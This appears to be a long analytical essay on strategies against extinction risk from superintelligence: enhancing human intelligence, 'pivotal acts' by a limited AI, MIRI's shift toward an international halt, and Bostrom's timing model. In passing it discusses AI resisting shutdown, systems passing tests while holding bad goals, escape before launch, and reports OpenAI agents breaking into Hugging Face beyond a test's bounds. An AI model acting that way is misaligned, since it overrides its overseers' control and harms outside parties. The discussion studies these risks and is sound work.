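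The argument is a version of a test that *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) proposes for people who think that changing a quantity in one direction would be bad overall. If they think that changing it in the other direction would also be bad, they should explain why the present level can't be improved on. If they can't, they may be showing status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. When a quantity can take many values, very few of them are better than the values on both sides, so it would be surprising if the actual value were one of those few.

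One of their examples of the bias comes from a survey of California electricity customers. One group had much more reliable service than the other, and each group chose among six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of the customers with reliable service chose to keep it, while fewer than 6% chose the cheaper, less reliable service. About 58% of the customers with unreliable service chose to keep it, and fewer than 6% chose the reliable service.

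Bostrom and Ord consider four ways of passing the test, and reject each in the case of intelligence:

- Evolution may already have found the best level. They reply that evolution favoured reproduction on the savanna, where large brains were costly to feed and dangerous to give birth to.
- The change may cost too much, as with American resistance to the metric system. They reply that schools and tax codes change all the time, and that the benefits would be permanent.
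- The risk may be too great. But the benefits may also be larger than anyone expects, and abler people could guard against other dangers.
- People may have no duty to create better-off people. Those alive now would still gain from the cures that a more intelligent generation discovered.

The philosopher Steve Clarke argues in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* (2016) that there is another way to pass the reversal test, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord believe.

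Benson-Tilsen's version has a more specific weakness. Bostrom and Ord ask whether enhancement would be good overall, and hardly anyone wants humanity to become less intelligent. Benson-Tilsen asks only about the risk of extinction from AI, so a critic can reject his first line by arguing that a less intelligent humanity might never have invented the computer chips and algorithms that superintelligence needs. This critic isn't defending the status quo, and can still oppose lowering intelligence because it would do so much harm in other ways.

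### Whether enhanced people would speed up AI

Benson-Tilsen's better argument is that good outcomes take more understanding than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut into a patient, but surgery that helps takes a lot of knowledge. Similarly, developers trying to build any powerful AI can keep learning from their failures, while those who want the first superintelligence to be safe have to get the theory right before they build it. Extra intelligence should therefore help safety more than it helps AI development in general.

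If making humans more intelligent sped up AI development and alignment research equally, it would not change which finished first. Suppose that at today's pace superintelligence is 20 years away and solving alignment would take 60. If enhancement doubled the speed of both, they would take 10 and 30 years, and superintelligence would still come first. To change the order, enhancement would have to speed up alignment research more than three times as much as AI development. AI companies pay very well, so without a halt to AI development, many of the enhanced people would probably work for them.

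Benson-Tilsen also hopes that more capable AI researchers would see the danger more clearly and refuse to continue. Any who did continue would find it harder to dismiss warnings from many people who were plainly more competent than they were. He acknowledges that very intelligent people can deceive themselves, but thinks this is harder when a danger feels concrete, as it does to people who understand it. But some AI company leaders already say that superintelligence could be catastrophic, and continue because they expect a rival to build it if they stop. Intelligence alone wouldn't remove that incentive, although more intelligent people might be better at negotiating a way out of it.

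A halt would reduce the danger, because enhanced people could not lawfully work on the forbidden methods. But it would also give a secret project more to gain from recruiting them. Under MIRI's draft treaty, a small team could still use up to 16 advanced chips without registering them. Enhanced researchers would presumably find better training methods with those chips than ordinary researchers could, and each improvement would make the limits on computing power less effective.

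Benson-Tilsen suspects that some of these objections are insincere. He argues that anyone who really believed society turns intelligence into harm would spend their time trying to fix society. That doesn't follow, because a person could think society is hard to fix and still sensibly decline to give it more power.

### Whether they would have good values

Yudkowsky and Soares say that humans come "pre-aligned", because enhanced people would have much the same brains and emotions as everyone else. They would also need only enough extra ability to design a safe superintelligence, not to become one. Their likeness to other people is an advantage over an AI system whose motives nobody understands, but human motives include ambition and cruelty. John von Neumann, whose mind Yudkowsky and Soares use as a benchmark along with Einstein's, favoured a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union.

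They acknowledge that enhanced people might try to seize power. They think the problem is manageable if the people chosen are already visibly kind, if their intelligence rises slowly, and if they work in a well-designed institution. The first two conditions fit adult enhancement much better than genetic enhancement, since nobody can tell whether an embryo will be kind. A genetic programme could wait until the children grew up and recruit only those who had shown good character. But it would have to create many more people than it needed, and those it rejected would be just as intelligent.

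Modest genetic changes are easier to trust than drastic ones. A child chosen from ten embryos could have been born to the same parents anyway. Someone produced by a dozen rounds of embryo selection would have a combination of genes unlike any previous person's, so the evidence that intelligent people tend to have ordinary human motives would apply less clearly to them.

### Access, coercion and harm to children

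Benson-Tilsen argues that enhancement would help the majority restrain dangerous minorities, but only if it is widely available. If just a few people had it, they might escape regulation or stop sharing everyone else's values. Embryo selection requires IVF, which is expensive and physically demanding, and Branwen doubts that more than about 10% of Americans would ever use it.

Current scores would also benefit some groups more than others, because they rely mainly on data from people of European descent. The schooling score that UC Davis describes explains almost none of the variation among people of colour. The developers of the commercial IQ score say the gap is smaller, with African Americans getting about two-thirds of the usual effect. Governments could pay for treatment and collect more varied data, but both would take time. Emily Merchant of UC Davis is less worried about a genetic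 divide than about how embryo screening could change social institutions, which could happen even if the scores predict very little.

Children might be harmed in ways that the scores don't show. Gusev discusses a study of British families in which the effects of genetic variants on a child's own IQ tended to be the opposite of the effects associated with the same variants in the parents. He doesn't take this literally, but he thinks it shows how poorly researchers understand what they are measuring. The commercial developers found that people with higher scores tended to have better health and fewer symptoms of several mental disorders. This is reassuring about small gains from selection, but it is little evidence about the effects of dozens of edits or rounds of selection that take children far outside the normal range.

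Coercion is a greater risk here than in ordinary fertility treatment, because the purpose would be to produce workers for a particular task. During the twentieth century, American states sterilised more than 60,000 people in the name of improving the population. Advocates today want parents to choose freely, and the children would also have to be free to choose another career. If 1 in 50 chose to work on alignment, a programme that needed 100 researchers would have to begin with 5,000 children. A government that believed those researchers were humanity's only hope would be tempted to start with fewer children and pressure them into the job.

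## Using one limited AI system to stop all others

Raising a generation of more intelligent researchers would take decades, and somebody would have to stop AI development in the meantime. Before MIRI began campaigning for a treaty, it had more hope that AI could help stop this development. The idea was that the first group to build a powerful AI system would give it one limited task that would prevent anyone else from building a dangerous system. Yudkowsky calls such a task a pivotal act.

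### What counts as a pivotal act

Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry on a reference site where Yudkowsky published much of his alignment work, defines pivotal acts as actions that will "make a large positive difference a billion years later". The definition is deliberately strict because researchers are tempted to stretch the term to cover whatever they already work on. Until about 2021, "pivotal" could also describe catastrophes, but it now describes only events that settle the outcome in humanity's favour or make a good outcome much more likely.

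The entry compares AI development to dealing cards until an ace turns up. A red ace is a superintelligence that turns out well, and a black ace is one that turns out badly. Raising the share of red aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal, whereas raising it from 50% to 51% would be very desirable but not pivotal. Curing cancer wouldn't be pivotal either, because the dealing would go on as before.

The entry's examples include stopping all hostile superintelligences, and using a limited AI system to copy fifty researchers' minds onto computers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed. Each researcher would have 27 years to think about alignment for every day that passed outside. Arbital lists a world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies as a borderline case.

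According to *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, the term "pivotal act" spread after 2020, mostly among people who picked it up from context and never read the definition. They usually use it to mean an act that stops other AI projects.

### Why a limited task might be easier

Developers could build an AI system that does a single job and lets people correct it or switch it off. This might be easier to align than a superintelligence built to pursue exactly what humanity would want on reflection and then left in charge, because the limited system would need much less information about human values.

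In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky sets a low standard for success. He would accept a system that completed the task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. The system still has to do something powerful. He writes that a sponge is perfectly safe, but building one doesn't stop a careless company from destroying the world six months later.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is to "burn all GPUs", the chips that developers use to train AI. He says he doesn't advocate this, and chose it as a mild overestimate of how powerful the act would need to be. The example is also a test for alignment proposals, since many methods that sound clever would plainly fail on a system powerful enough to do this.

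The plan as a whole has four premises:

1. A system can be strong enough for the task and still be safe to run.
2. Careful people build it before anyone builds a dangerous one.
3. The act works.
4. The world afterwards stays stable long enough for someone to solve alignment.

If each premise had a 50% chance of being true given the ones before it, the plan would have about a 6% chance of success.

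The second premise requires a long enough lead to finish the safety work. MIRI's treaty paper puts the nearest Chinese company only about six months behind the Americans, which would leave little time for safety checks. The third premise is doubtful because even a brilliant plan takes factories, parts and months of testing, which suppliers and rivals would probably notice. Stuxnet is thought to have destroyed only about a tenth of the Iranian centrifuges at its target, while a pivotal act would have to stop nearly every other AI developer.

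The fourth premise may be the hardest to meet. One commenter on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), an essay by the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch, argued that if the team destroyed the chips, every government would treat it as an enemy and countries would rebuild their chip factories. Another agreed that destroying the chips wouldn't be a pivotal act unless something also stopped people from making more. The first commenter concluded that the team would need to be able to defeat every army and then govern the world, or at least persuade governments to obey it. A system that could do all this safely might be almost as hard to build as a fully aligned superintelligence, and the plan would then lose its main advantage.

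### Why Yudkowsky gave up on the first premise

Yudkowsky concludes in *AGI Ruin* that "there are no pivotal weak acts". If people could stop every other AI project without a new AI system, they could do it now. They need the system because it can work out things they can't, so they can't predict all the effects of its plan.

Mathematics is an exception, since a simple program can check a proof however clever its author was. Arbital considers a system confined to proving theorems that people have chosen in advance, but nobody has thought of a theorem whose proof would save the world.

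Training such a system would also be hard because developers can't let it fail a thousand times at destroying the world's chips, the way they can let a system lose a million games of chess. It would have to learn on safe, inexpensive tasks and then succeed at a very different one. Its alignment would have to carry over too, but Yudkowsky expects ability to carry over much further than alignment. Training can correct false beliefs because they lead to wrong predictions, but a system with a bad goal may still do well on every test.

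The system would also have to let people switch it off, even though being off would prevent it from achieving its goal. MIRI tried and failed to find a consistent formula for an agent that would accept being shut down without trying to cause the shutdown. Yudkowsky compares training an AI to accept shutdown to teaching it arithmetic with one exception, that 222 + 222 = 555. The exception might hold on familiar problems, but would very probably fail on new ones.

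These arguments are about systems nobody has built, so they can't show how likely failure is. But the Hugging Face break-in fits Yudkowsky's worry. OpenAI's agents were already able to attack a real company while OpenAI couldn't keep them within the bounds of a test.

How strong the system must be also depends on politics. A commenter on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* described a trade-off in which a team with less political ability needs more technical ability, and vice versa. A team with no allies would need a system that could overcome every government. If the United States and China already wanted a halt, a much weaker system that searched satellite images for hidden data centres might help a great deal, and inspectors could check its findings. So there may be useful acts that a weak system could perform, but only for people who have already persuaded governments to cooperate.

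### Critch's objection to planning one

Critch agrees that if the first developer is careful but the world lets others continue, one of those others will probably cause human extinction. He disagrees that the first developer should therefore shut them down by force. He thinks that just planning to do so causes harm, years before any system is ready.

A company with this plan would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary. Other organisations would be reluctant to work with it. As the company grew, employees would start to suspect one another of disloyalty to the plan. Once they had a powerful system, they would feel pressure to use it before rivals could defend themselves, perhaps without checking it properly.

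Rivals would learn of the plan when employees changed jobs. The rivals might fear for their property and even their physical safety, and would try harder to build advanced AI first. In a second essay, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch adds that a chief executive should be nervous about employing people who are prepared to sabotage other companies for the greater good, since they might do the same to their own company.

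Some readers replied that AI companies already have so many reasons to race that one more would make little difference. That is plausible for commercial competition, but governments might react very differently to a company that planned to disable their computers.

Another reader suggested that nobody should set out to perform a pivotal act, but that a well-meaning team should perform one if it happened to be able to. The team would weigh the risk that its own system was misaligned against the risk of waiting for someone else's system. The reader asked whether there was any reason to expect teams to be biased when weighing these risks.

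Even unbiased teams would be dangerous under this rule, because the first team to misjudge its system could act for everyone. Suppose five teams have misaligned systems, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that its own is safe. The chance that at least one makes this mistake is 41%. Requiring several groups to all agree reduces this danger but makes it more likely that nobody acts when somebody should.

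### Whether legitimate steps would be fast enough

Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to shut down dangerous AI in an emergency by disabling hardware, but that AI companies shouldn't plan to do this themselves. He wants the companies to show what their systems can do to neutral, influential outsiders, who would then help bring in regulation.

*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* distinguishes a pivotal act from a pivotal process, in which many states and companies each make part of the change. Its hypothetical example is an "AI immune system", a much more secure internet with equipment that physically shuts down hardware running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one company imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if different countries designed, approved and installed the parts, in which case the world wouldn't change all at once.

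Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounded less frightening than his own only because it was vaguer. He asked who would run the equipment, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He said he had talked about burning GPUs to be open about how scary such things are. These are fair questions, although Critch had offered the immune system only to show how an outcome could come about, and had said it needed a lot more detail.

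The other main reply is that legitimate steps are too slow. A commenter on Critch's first essay pointed to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more infectious or deadly to study them. Governments had not banned it, even though people understand why plagues are frightening and there is no giant economic incentive to do the research. AI is harder to regulate on both counts. In May 2025 Trump ordered a pause in American federal funding for the most dangerous work of this kind, but there is still no worldwide ban.

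Someone else in the discussion noted a weakness in the comparison. A new virus mainly threatens individuals, while a convincing demonstration that an AI system could overthrow a government would threaten lawmakers, who might respond much faster.

The commenter who raised gain-of-function research also claimed that aiming to act alone was more likely to succeed than aiming for joint action "by multiple orders of magnitude". That means at least a hundred times more likely, so anyone who gives an international halt more than a 1% chance can't accept the claim. About a year later, the commenter conceded that governments had moved at least slightly closer to stopping AI development than the original comment had implied.

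Events in 2026 partly support Critch's view. Companies' models showed alarming abilities before anyone built superintelligence, and the White House responded to Anthropic's Mythos. But the White House did not limit how capable models could become, so the worry about speed remains.

### How MIRI came to advocate a halt

MIRI has changed its mind several times. Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. By about 2003 he had decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment.

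Wei Dai, a longtime critic of the strategy, says that MIRI's plan in about 2013 was to build a world-altering "Friendly AI". A commenter on Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* recalls that MIRI deliberately switched around 2016 to designing a limited system that would stabilise the world so that others could solve the full problem later. Another commenter, who has spent years around MIRI's researchers, remembers its central plan as making progress on alignment and building up the research field, and doubts that MIRI mainly intended to build the system itself.

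Dai argues that the 2013 plan was bad even if alignment had been easy. A small team could never have been confident it had found every hidden problem, so it would either have left its system off, making the plan pointless, or taken a reckless gamble by switching it on. Most of the world wouldn't have trusted the team with that much power. He also thinks the plan encouraged DeepMind and OpenAI to join the race.

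The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts this last point. He guesses that DeepMind's founders expected MIRI to fail at building powerful AI, so they had no reason to race against it. MIRI's public warnings may have drawn more people into the field than any plan of its own to build AI. Byrnes adds that the case for the plan was always that every alternative was worse, so listing the plan's faults doesn't refute that case.

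MIRI announced in December 2020 that the research programme it began in 2017 had "largely failed". It reconsidered its strategy over the next two years and changed course in 2023. In its *Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI (2024) explains that until recently it had "much more hope" in a solution that depended on aligned AI, because the difficulties of an international halt were obvious. It changed its mind because it became less hopeful that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, and because the public and politicians took its warnings more seriously than it had expected. At a US Senate forum in 2023, the majority leader opened by asking the guests how likely they thought an AI doomsday was.

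MIRI's new priorities were policy and public communication, with research third. Its *Communications Strategy* (2024) states the objective as convincing major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. In its strategy update, MIRI called such policy efforts "very unlikely to save us", but thought all the other plans it knew of were even less likely to work. Lisa Thiergart of MIRI dissented in a footnote, arguing that the organisation was better suited to research and should concentrate on technical work that could support regulation.

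### Whether a treaty backed by force is different

A commenter on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* describes MIRI's campaign for an international ban as work on a pivotal act. The ban would fit Arbital's definition if it gave people enough time to solve alignment. In the worst case, enforcing it would also involve similar means, since MIRI's draft treaty would let members sabotage, seize or bomb data centres. Yudkowsky's question to Critch about countries that refuse to be monitored therefore also applies to his own organisation's proposal.

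But the treaty is fundamentally different because it wouldn't need a powerful new AI system, so it doesn't depend on the premise that Yudkowsky came to reject. A mistake by inspectors or air forces could have terrible results, even a nuclear war, but nobody would have put a misaligned superintelligence in control of the world's computers.

Legitimacy also has practical effects, because much of the harm Critch describes comes from one company preparing to act without permission. Under a treaty, governments would know the rules beforehand, could avoid an attack by following them, and could argue about the evidence. An open agreement would also give companies less reason to race, because their rivals would have to stop too.

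These advantages are smaller for countries that never join. They would not have agreed to the rules, and a single member could still attack them. To such a country, the treaty might look like a group of powerful states doing together what Critch didn't want one company to do. The country would at least know what would provoke an attack, but it might respond by hiding its data centres or building weapons to defend them.

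## What forgoing general AI would cost

A halt could cause other harms besides a war over hidden data centres. Some come from doing without superintelligence, such as deaths it might have prevented, and these grow with every year of waiting. Others come from enforcement, and governments could reduce many of them by designing the halt well.

### Bostrom's break-even risk

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) makes the most developed case against a long halt. It compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, whereas supporters of a ban often compare it to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and an aligned superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

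His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it, and looks only at how long people now alive can expect to live:

1. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left.
2. After a successful launch, better medicine gives everyone the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. People then live for another 1,400 years on average.
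3. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, the average person can expect (1 − *x*) × 1,400 more years.
4. Launching is better than never launching if this is more than 40 years, which means that *x* must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The break-even risk is therefore one minus the ratio of life expectancy without superintelligence to life expectancy with it. If superintelligence added only 20 years to a life expectancy of 40, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. Bostrom told a critic that he means only that launching would raise life expectancy at any risk below 97%, not that a 97% risk is acceptable.

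### The best date to launch

Developers could also wait while safety research reduces the risk. Suppose the risk is 50% and a year of research cuts it by a tenth, to 45%. In Bostrom's model, about 2.5% of people die of ordinary causes in that year. Waiting still raises a person's chance of living to see a successful launch from 50% to about 53.6%, so it is worthwhile. If the risk is 15%, another year of research lowers that chance from 85% to 84.4%, so launching is better.

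In symbols, let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before launch, *m*₁ the rate after it, and *r* the rate at which research reduces the risk. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*). If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, this is about 19%, however high the risk was at the start. The waits are as follows:

| Yearly cut in risk | Starting risk 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
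|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

Bostrom's table has 14.3 years instead of 31.4, a misprint that a reader caught. The waits are longest when research progresses at a moderate speed, because waiting gains nothing if research achieves nothing, and very fast research is soon complete.

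Bostrom then adds three complications. People may care less about years in the distant future, which makes centuries of extra life worth less and favours waiting. Life after superintelligence may be better as well as longer, which favours hurrying. And most people value their next ten years more than ten years a millennium from now, so few would toss a coin to either double their remaining life or die immediately. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, adding each complication in turn gives these waits:

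| Assumptions | Starting risk 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| Future years discounted at 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years | 17.4 years |
| Life also twice as good after launch | Launch at once | 6.7 years | 11.1 years | 12.8 years |
| Extra years also worth less and less | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years | 14.1 years |

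These complications change the break-even risk much more than they change the waits. Discounting at 3% lowers it from 97% to 44%, and also assuming that life becomes twice as good raises it to 72%.

### Short halts and permanent ones

Bostrom concludes that a pause should usually be short and come late. He expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built a general AI system, when they can study the system itself. In his main scenarios, the first 16 months of a pause at that point cut the risk nearly in half. The next five years cut the remaining risk by only about a quarter, or by about 40% in the more hopeful scenarios. The best pause therefore typically lasts between a few months and a few years.

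A permanent halt is best in Bostrom's models only when the risk is very high and research hardly reduces it. Discounting widens the range of cases where a halt is best, so that with no safety progress, a 50% risk is enough to justify never launching. Bostrom adds that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

His late pause depends on researchers being able to study a finished superintelligence safely, since the model counts danger only from launch. Yudkowsky and Soares would not accept that assumption. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and a far more capable system might break out before anyone launched it.

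Pessimists could still accept most of Bostrom's method. If the starting risk is 95% and research reduces it by 1% a year, the optimal wait is 31 years in the simple model and 93 years in the version with discounting. A pessimist who expects progress to be that slow therefore has a case for a halt lasting decades, even counting only people alive now.

### Testing the assumptions

The best date depends heavily on how fast safety research reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. With discounting and a starting risk of 95%, the wait falls from 93 years to 17 if research cuts the risk by 10% a year, and to five if research halves it each year. A halt could change that rate, since researchers would have more time but no stronger systems to study.

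Bostrom's model also overstates how many people would die during a short delay. About 0.8% of the world's population dies each year (170,000 people a day, or 62 million a year), but the model uses 2.5%. It assumes that people have an average of 40 years left and the same chance of dying each year, but most people die old. At a death rate of 0.8%, the best time to launch would be when the risk had fallen to 6%, not 19%. Starting from a risk of 50%, the wait would be about 20 years instead of nine, or somewhat less because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age.

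The best time to launch also depends on a person's age. By the same formula, an 80-year-old with a 5% chance of dying this year should want a launch once the risk is below about 32%. A healthy 20-year-old already has the death rate Bostrom expects superintelligence to bring, so she gains nothing yet from hurrying. Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch, and argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off would shorten the wait.

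Bostrom says in the discussion beneath *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he picked the life expectancy of 1,400 years "somewhat arbitrarily". If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, raising that figure to a million years would shorten the wait only from 9.4 years to 9.1, while lowering it to 60 years would lengthen the wait to about 20 years.

The result therefore depends on superintelligence preventing most deaths from ageing, and on most people getting the treatments. One commenter asked whether only billionaires would get them. Another objected that the model leaves out outcomes worse than death, such as a small group using an obedient AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude.

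Medicine might also extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom calculates that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years for superintelligence would do no more harm than waiting ten years does now. Success with narrow AI in medicine would therefore make a long halt easier to justify. Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely such medical progress is, which a commenter called a glaring omission.

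### When future generations count

Bostrom's paper counts only people now alive. He told critics that he does not claim this view is correct and meant it as one part of a more complicated answer. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that people also care about future generations. He thinks most people would refuse even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000.

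The evidence about what people want is mixed. Governments plan to store nuclear waste safely for hundreds of years, which suggests some concern for the distant future. But a commenter on Bostrom's paper cited a survey in which people who were asked directly did not consider human extinction uniquely bad.

Another commenter noticed that the model gives the same score to a 97% chance that everyone dies and to the certain death of 97% of people, after which the survivors live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second outcome monstrous, but the first is worse for future generations because they would probably never exist.

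Even a little concern for future people makes the wait before launch much longer. One reader reran the model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for later generations. With a risk that starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the wait grew from eight months to 11 years. Those people could still expect to live about 1,000 years, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%.

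Someone who gives future generations full weight would replace the yearly chance that a person dies with the yearly chance that something other than superintelligence destroys humanity. Damon Binder built a model of this kind in 2021. If that yearly chance is 0.1%, the risk from superintelligence starts at 50%, and research cuts that risk by 10% a year, the best time to launch is after about 38 years, when the risk has fallen below 1%.

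The same reasoning counts against a permanent ban. If the risk of extinction stayed at 0.1% a year, humanity would last 1,000 years on average. If an aligned superintelligence cut that risk to a hundredth, the average would be 100,000 years. Launching would then be better than never launching as long as the chance of the launch causing extinction was below 99%, though waiting for a lower chance would be better still. A permanent ban would be right only if research could never get that chance below 99%, or if people could make themselves nearly as safe in some other way.

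In 2003 Bostrom argued that a delay of over 10 million years could be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by one percentage point. The essay *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* disputes giving human survival so much weight. Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI and opposes a long halt, adds that values could change greatly over such a delay, because if human values are fragile enough for an AI system to lose them, people might lose them too. This is a good objection to a delay of millennia but a weak one to a halt of 40 years.

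### What a rushed attempt would forfeit

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a rushed attempt would forfeit the benefits it was meant to bring, because the resulting superintelligence would kill everyone, including the patients it could have cured. On their view, those patients would lose almost nothing by waiting.

This reply is very strong if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the danger, but fairly weak if they are not. If an immediate launch had a 95% chance of killing everyone, it would have only a 5% chance of saving the 62 million people due to die in the next year. Waiting a year would then lead to about 3 million more deaths on average, and a year of research would make up for them if it reduced the risk by only 0.04 percentage points. If the risk were 5%, a year's delay would lead to about 59 million more deaths on average, and research would have to reduce the risk by 0.7 points,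 or about a seventh.

They recommend brain preservation for people who would die during a halt, which could further reduce the harm of waiting. Bostrom thinks there is a reasonable chance that existing methods preserve enough of the brain for later revival. But hardly anyone has signed up in decades, so at present it would help very few people.

### Pandemics and war

Superintelligence might also have reduced other dangers. Bostrom suggests it could help governments avoid wars and defend people against new biological weapons, but he gives no figures. The best-known estimates of these dangers come from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). Ord estimates a 1 in 30 chance that engineered pandemics will cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects) within the next hundred years, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that nuclear war will.

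If Ord's pandemic risk were spread evenly over the century, humanity would face a risk of about 0.7% during a 20-year halt and 6.6% during a 200-year halt. These figures are upper limits on the risk that superintelligence could have prevented. A pessimist who puts the risk from misalignment at 50% would gladly accept a 0.7% risk to reduce it, but the risk during a halt lasting centuries is harder to dismiss.

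These estimates are uncertain. Ord's are personal judgements that he says could easily be three times too high or too low. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, biosecurity experts put the chance that engineered pathogens would wipe out humanity by 2100 at 1%, while the typical forecaster with a strong record put it at 0.01%. None of these figures measures how much AI would help. AI could also make pandemics more likely by helping people design pathogens, and people could still use existing systems for that during a halt.

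### Surveillance and state power

Bostrom warns that enforcement could create a control system that pushes the world toward totalitarianism. In 2023 Barnett argued that a halt lasting more than a few decades would plausibly need a global police state, because training keeps getting cheaper. He estimated that 10^24 operations, the upper limit in MIRI's draft treaty, would cost around $1 million. The price of computing has halved every two to three years, and one estimate found that better methods in computer vision halved the computation needed about every nine months. If both trends continued, the same result would cost about $2,500 after five years.

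Inspectors would then have to watch ordinary people as well as data centres. Barnett cites Bostrom's earlier thought experiment, in which everyone wears a collar of cameras and microphones and officials review anything suspicious. Such a system might also do damage that outlasts the halt. Barnett points to eastern Germany, where people still vote differently from western Germans decades after the end of communist rule.

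A commenter on Bostrom's paper replied that governments already control nuclear material and chemical and biological weapons without totalitarianism, and that large data centres are currently no harder to control. This argument is convincing for a halt of a few years, while dangerous training still takes thousands of chips. A longer halt would need limits on research like those in MIRI's treaty, which would not affect people's home computers but would restrict what scientists may study and publish.

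A halt could concentrate power through exemptions as well as surveillance. Bostrom warns that an exemption for national security would move AI development into the military, where outsiders could see less of it and a faction might use it to stage a coup. A halt that also binds the government, as the British draft bill would, avoids this problem if somebody can check that the government complies. Superintelligence could give whoever controls it far more power than any inspector would have, so tyranny is a risk with or without a halt.

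### Temporary halts that stay in place

Barnett also argues that a halt meant to be temporary may never end. In 2023 he put the chance that governments would delay advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed end date, at between 10% and 50%. He describes three ways this could happen, each with a precedent:

- Governments could ban the technology outright, as many have banned human cloning.
- They could keep extending a short pause. In 2011 Germany suspended some of its nuclear power for three months after the Fukushima accident, and then decided to phase it out completely.
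- They could regulate so strictly that hardly anyone builds anything. American nuclear capacity has barely grown since 1990, although new plants are legal.

A safety test might have the same effect. Barnett doubts that companies could prove within decades that a system wasn't hiding its intentions, as such a test would require. Bostrom adds that the people in charge might always be healthy enough to prefer waiting a little longer, so they could keep extending the delay.

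But some moratoriums do end. Scientists paused work on recombinant DNA in 1974 and soon resumed it under safety rules, and the US government paused funding for gain-of-function research in 2014 and lifted the pause in 2017. *Bostrom Goes Unheard* puts the chance that people hold off general AI indefinitely at between 1% and 10%, which is lower than Barnett's estimate. The two estimates measure different things, since Barnett's would count a 15-year delay, which is hardly indefinite.

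Barnett's two arguments also limit each other, because if a long halt will collapse without a police state, a halt without one is unlikely to become permanent. Pessimists can also reply that a halt should continue until someone can show that superintelligence is safe. That fairly answers the complaint about safety tests, but not the German example, in which politics rather than new safety evidence could keep a halt in place. A law that expired unless legislators renewed it would reduce that risk, whereas MIRI's draft treaty lets either founding member keep the halt in place.

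### Hardware that builds up during a halt

If companies kept making chips while training was illegal, training runs could grow abruptly once the halt ended. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. At that rate, the world would have about 1,000 times as much after five years. Developers could then scale up within months instead of step by step, and would have little time to learn from the systems in between. Better training methods discovered during the halt would make the jump larger.

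This effect has no close precedent, so its size is a guess. A thousandfold increase is probably too high, because companies would buy fewer chips if they couldn't train larger models. They would still want some chips to run existing models for customers.

The commenter who compared data centres to nuclear material replied that a proper halt would also stop progress in chips and methods. Governments could instead lift the halt gradually. If they tripled the legal limit on training every six months, developers would take about three years to use a thousandfold increase. But this works only if governments end the halt deliberately. A halt that leaves the world's chips in place is most dangerous if the agreement collapses in a dispute, because each country would then have a strong reason to use all its chips at once.

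### Development by less careful groups

A halt could also move AI development to whoever cares least about the rules. Barnett compares halting AI to eliminating tax havens, which governments have failed to do because a country that refuses to cooperate gains so much. AI could make such a country far richer than low taxes can. Bostrom worries that the work would continue in secret programmes or in the least cooperative states.

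Money can move easily between countries, but an AI developer that left a country with a ban would have to smuggle its chips or rent chips from a country outside the agreement. That makes AI easier to contain than tax avoidance while chips are scarce, though some chip smuggling has already succeeded.

The leading developer could avoid the problem by pausing alone for no longer than its lead. Bostrom finds this relatively attractive because it needs no new enforcement and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But current leads last only months, and a longer pause by one country could raise global risk.

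How much this objection matters also depends on how careful the current developers are. OpenAI missed several warning signs before its agents broke into Hugging Face. If the leading companies would probably fail to align superintelligence, replacing them with a slower but less careful group might reduce the risk, because superintelligence would arrive later.

### War over enforcement

Barnett argues that an indefinite halt might require war against countries that refuse to join. Bostrom adds that members could fight over accusations of cheating, which might be false. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over alleged banned weapons programmes, but searchers later found no stockpiles. Evidence about a secret AI project could be even more ambiguous, because the same chips can do legal or illegal work.

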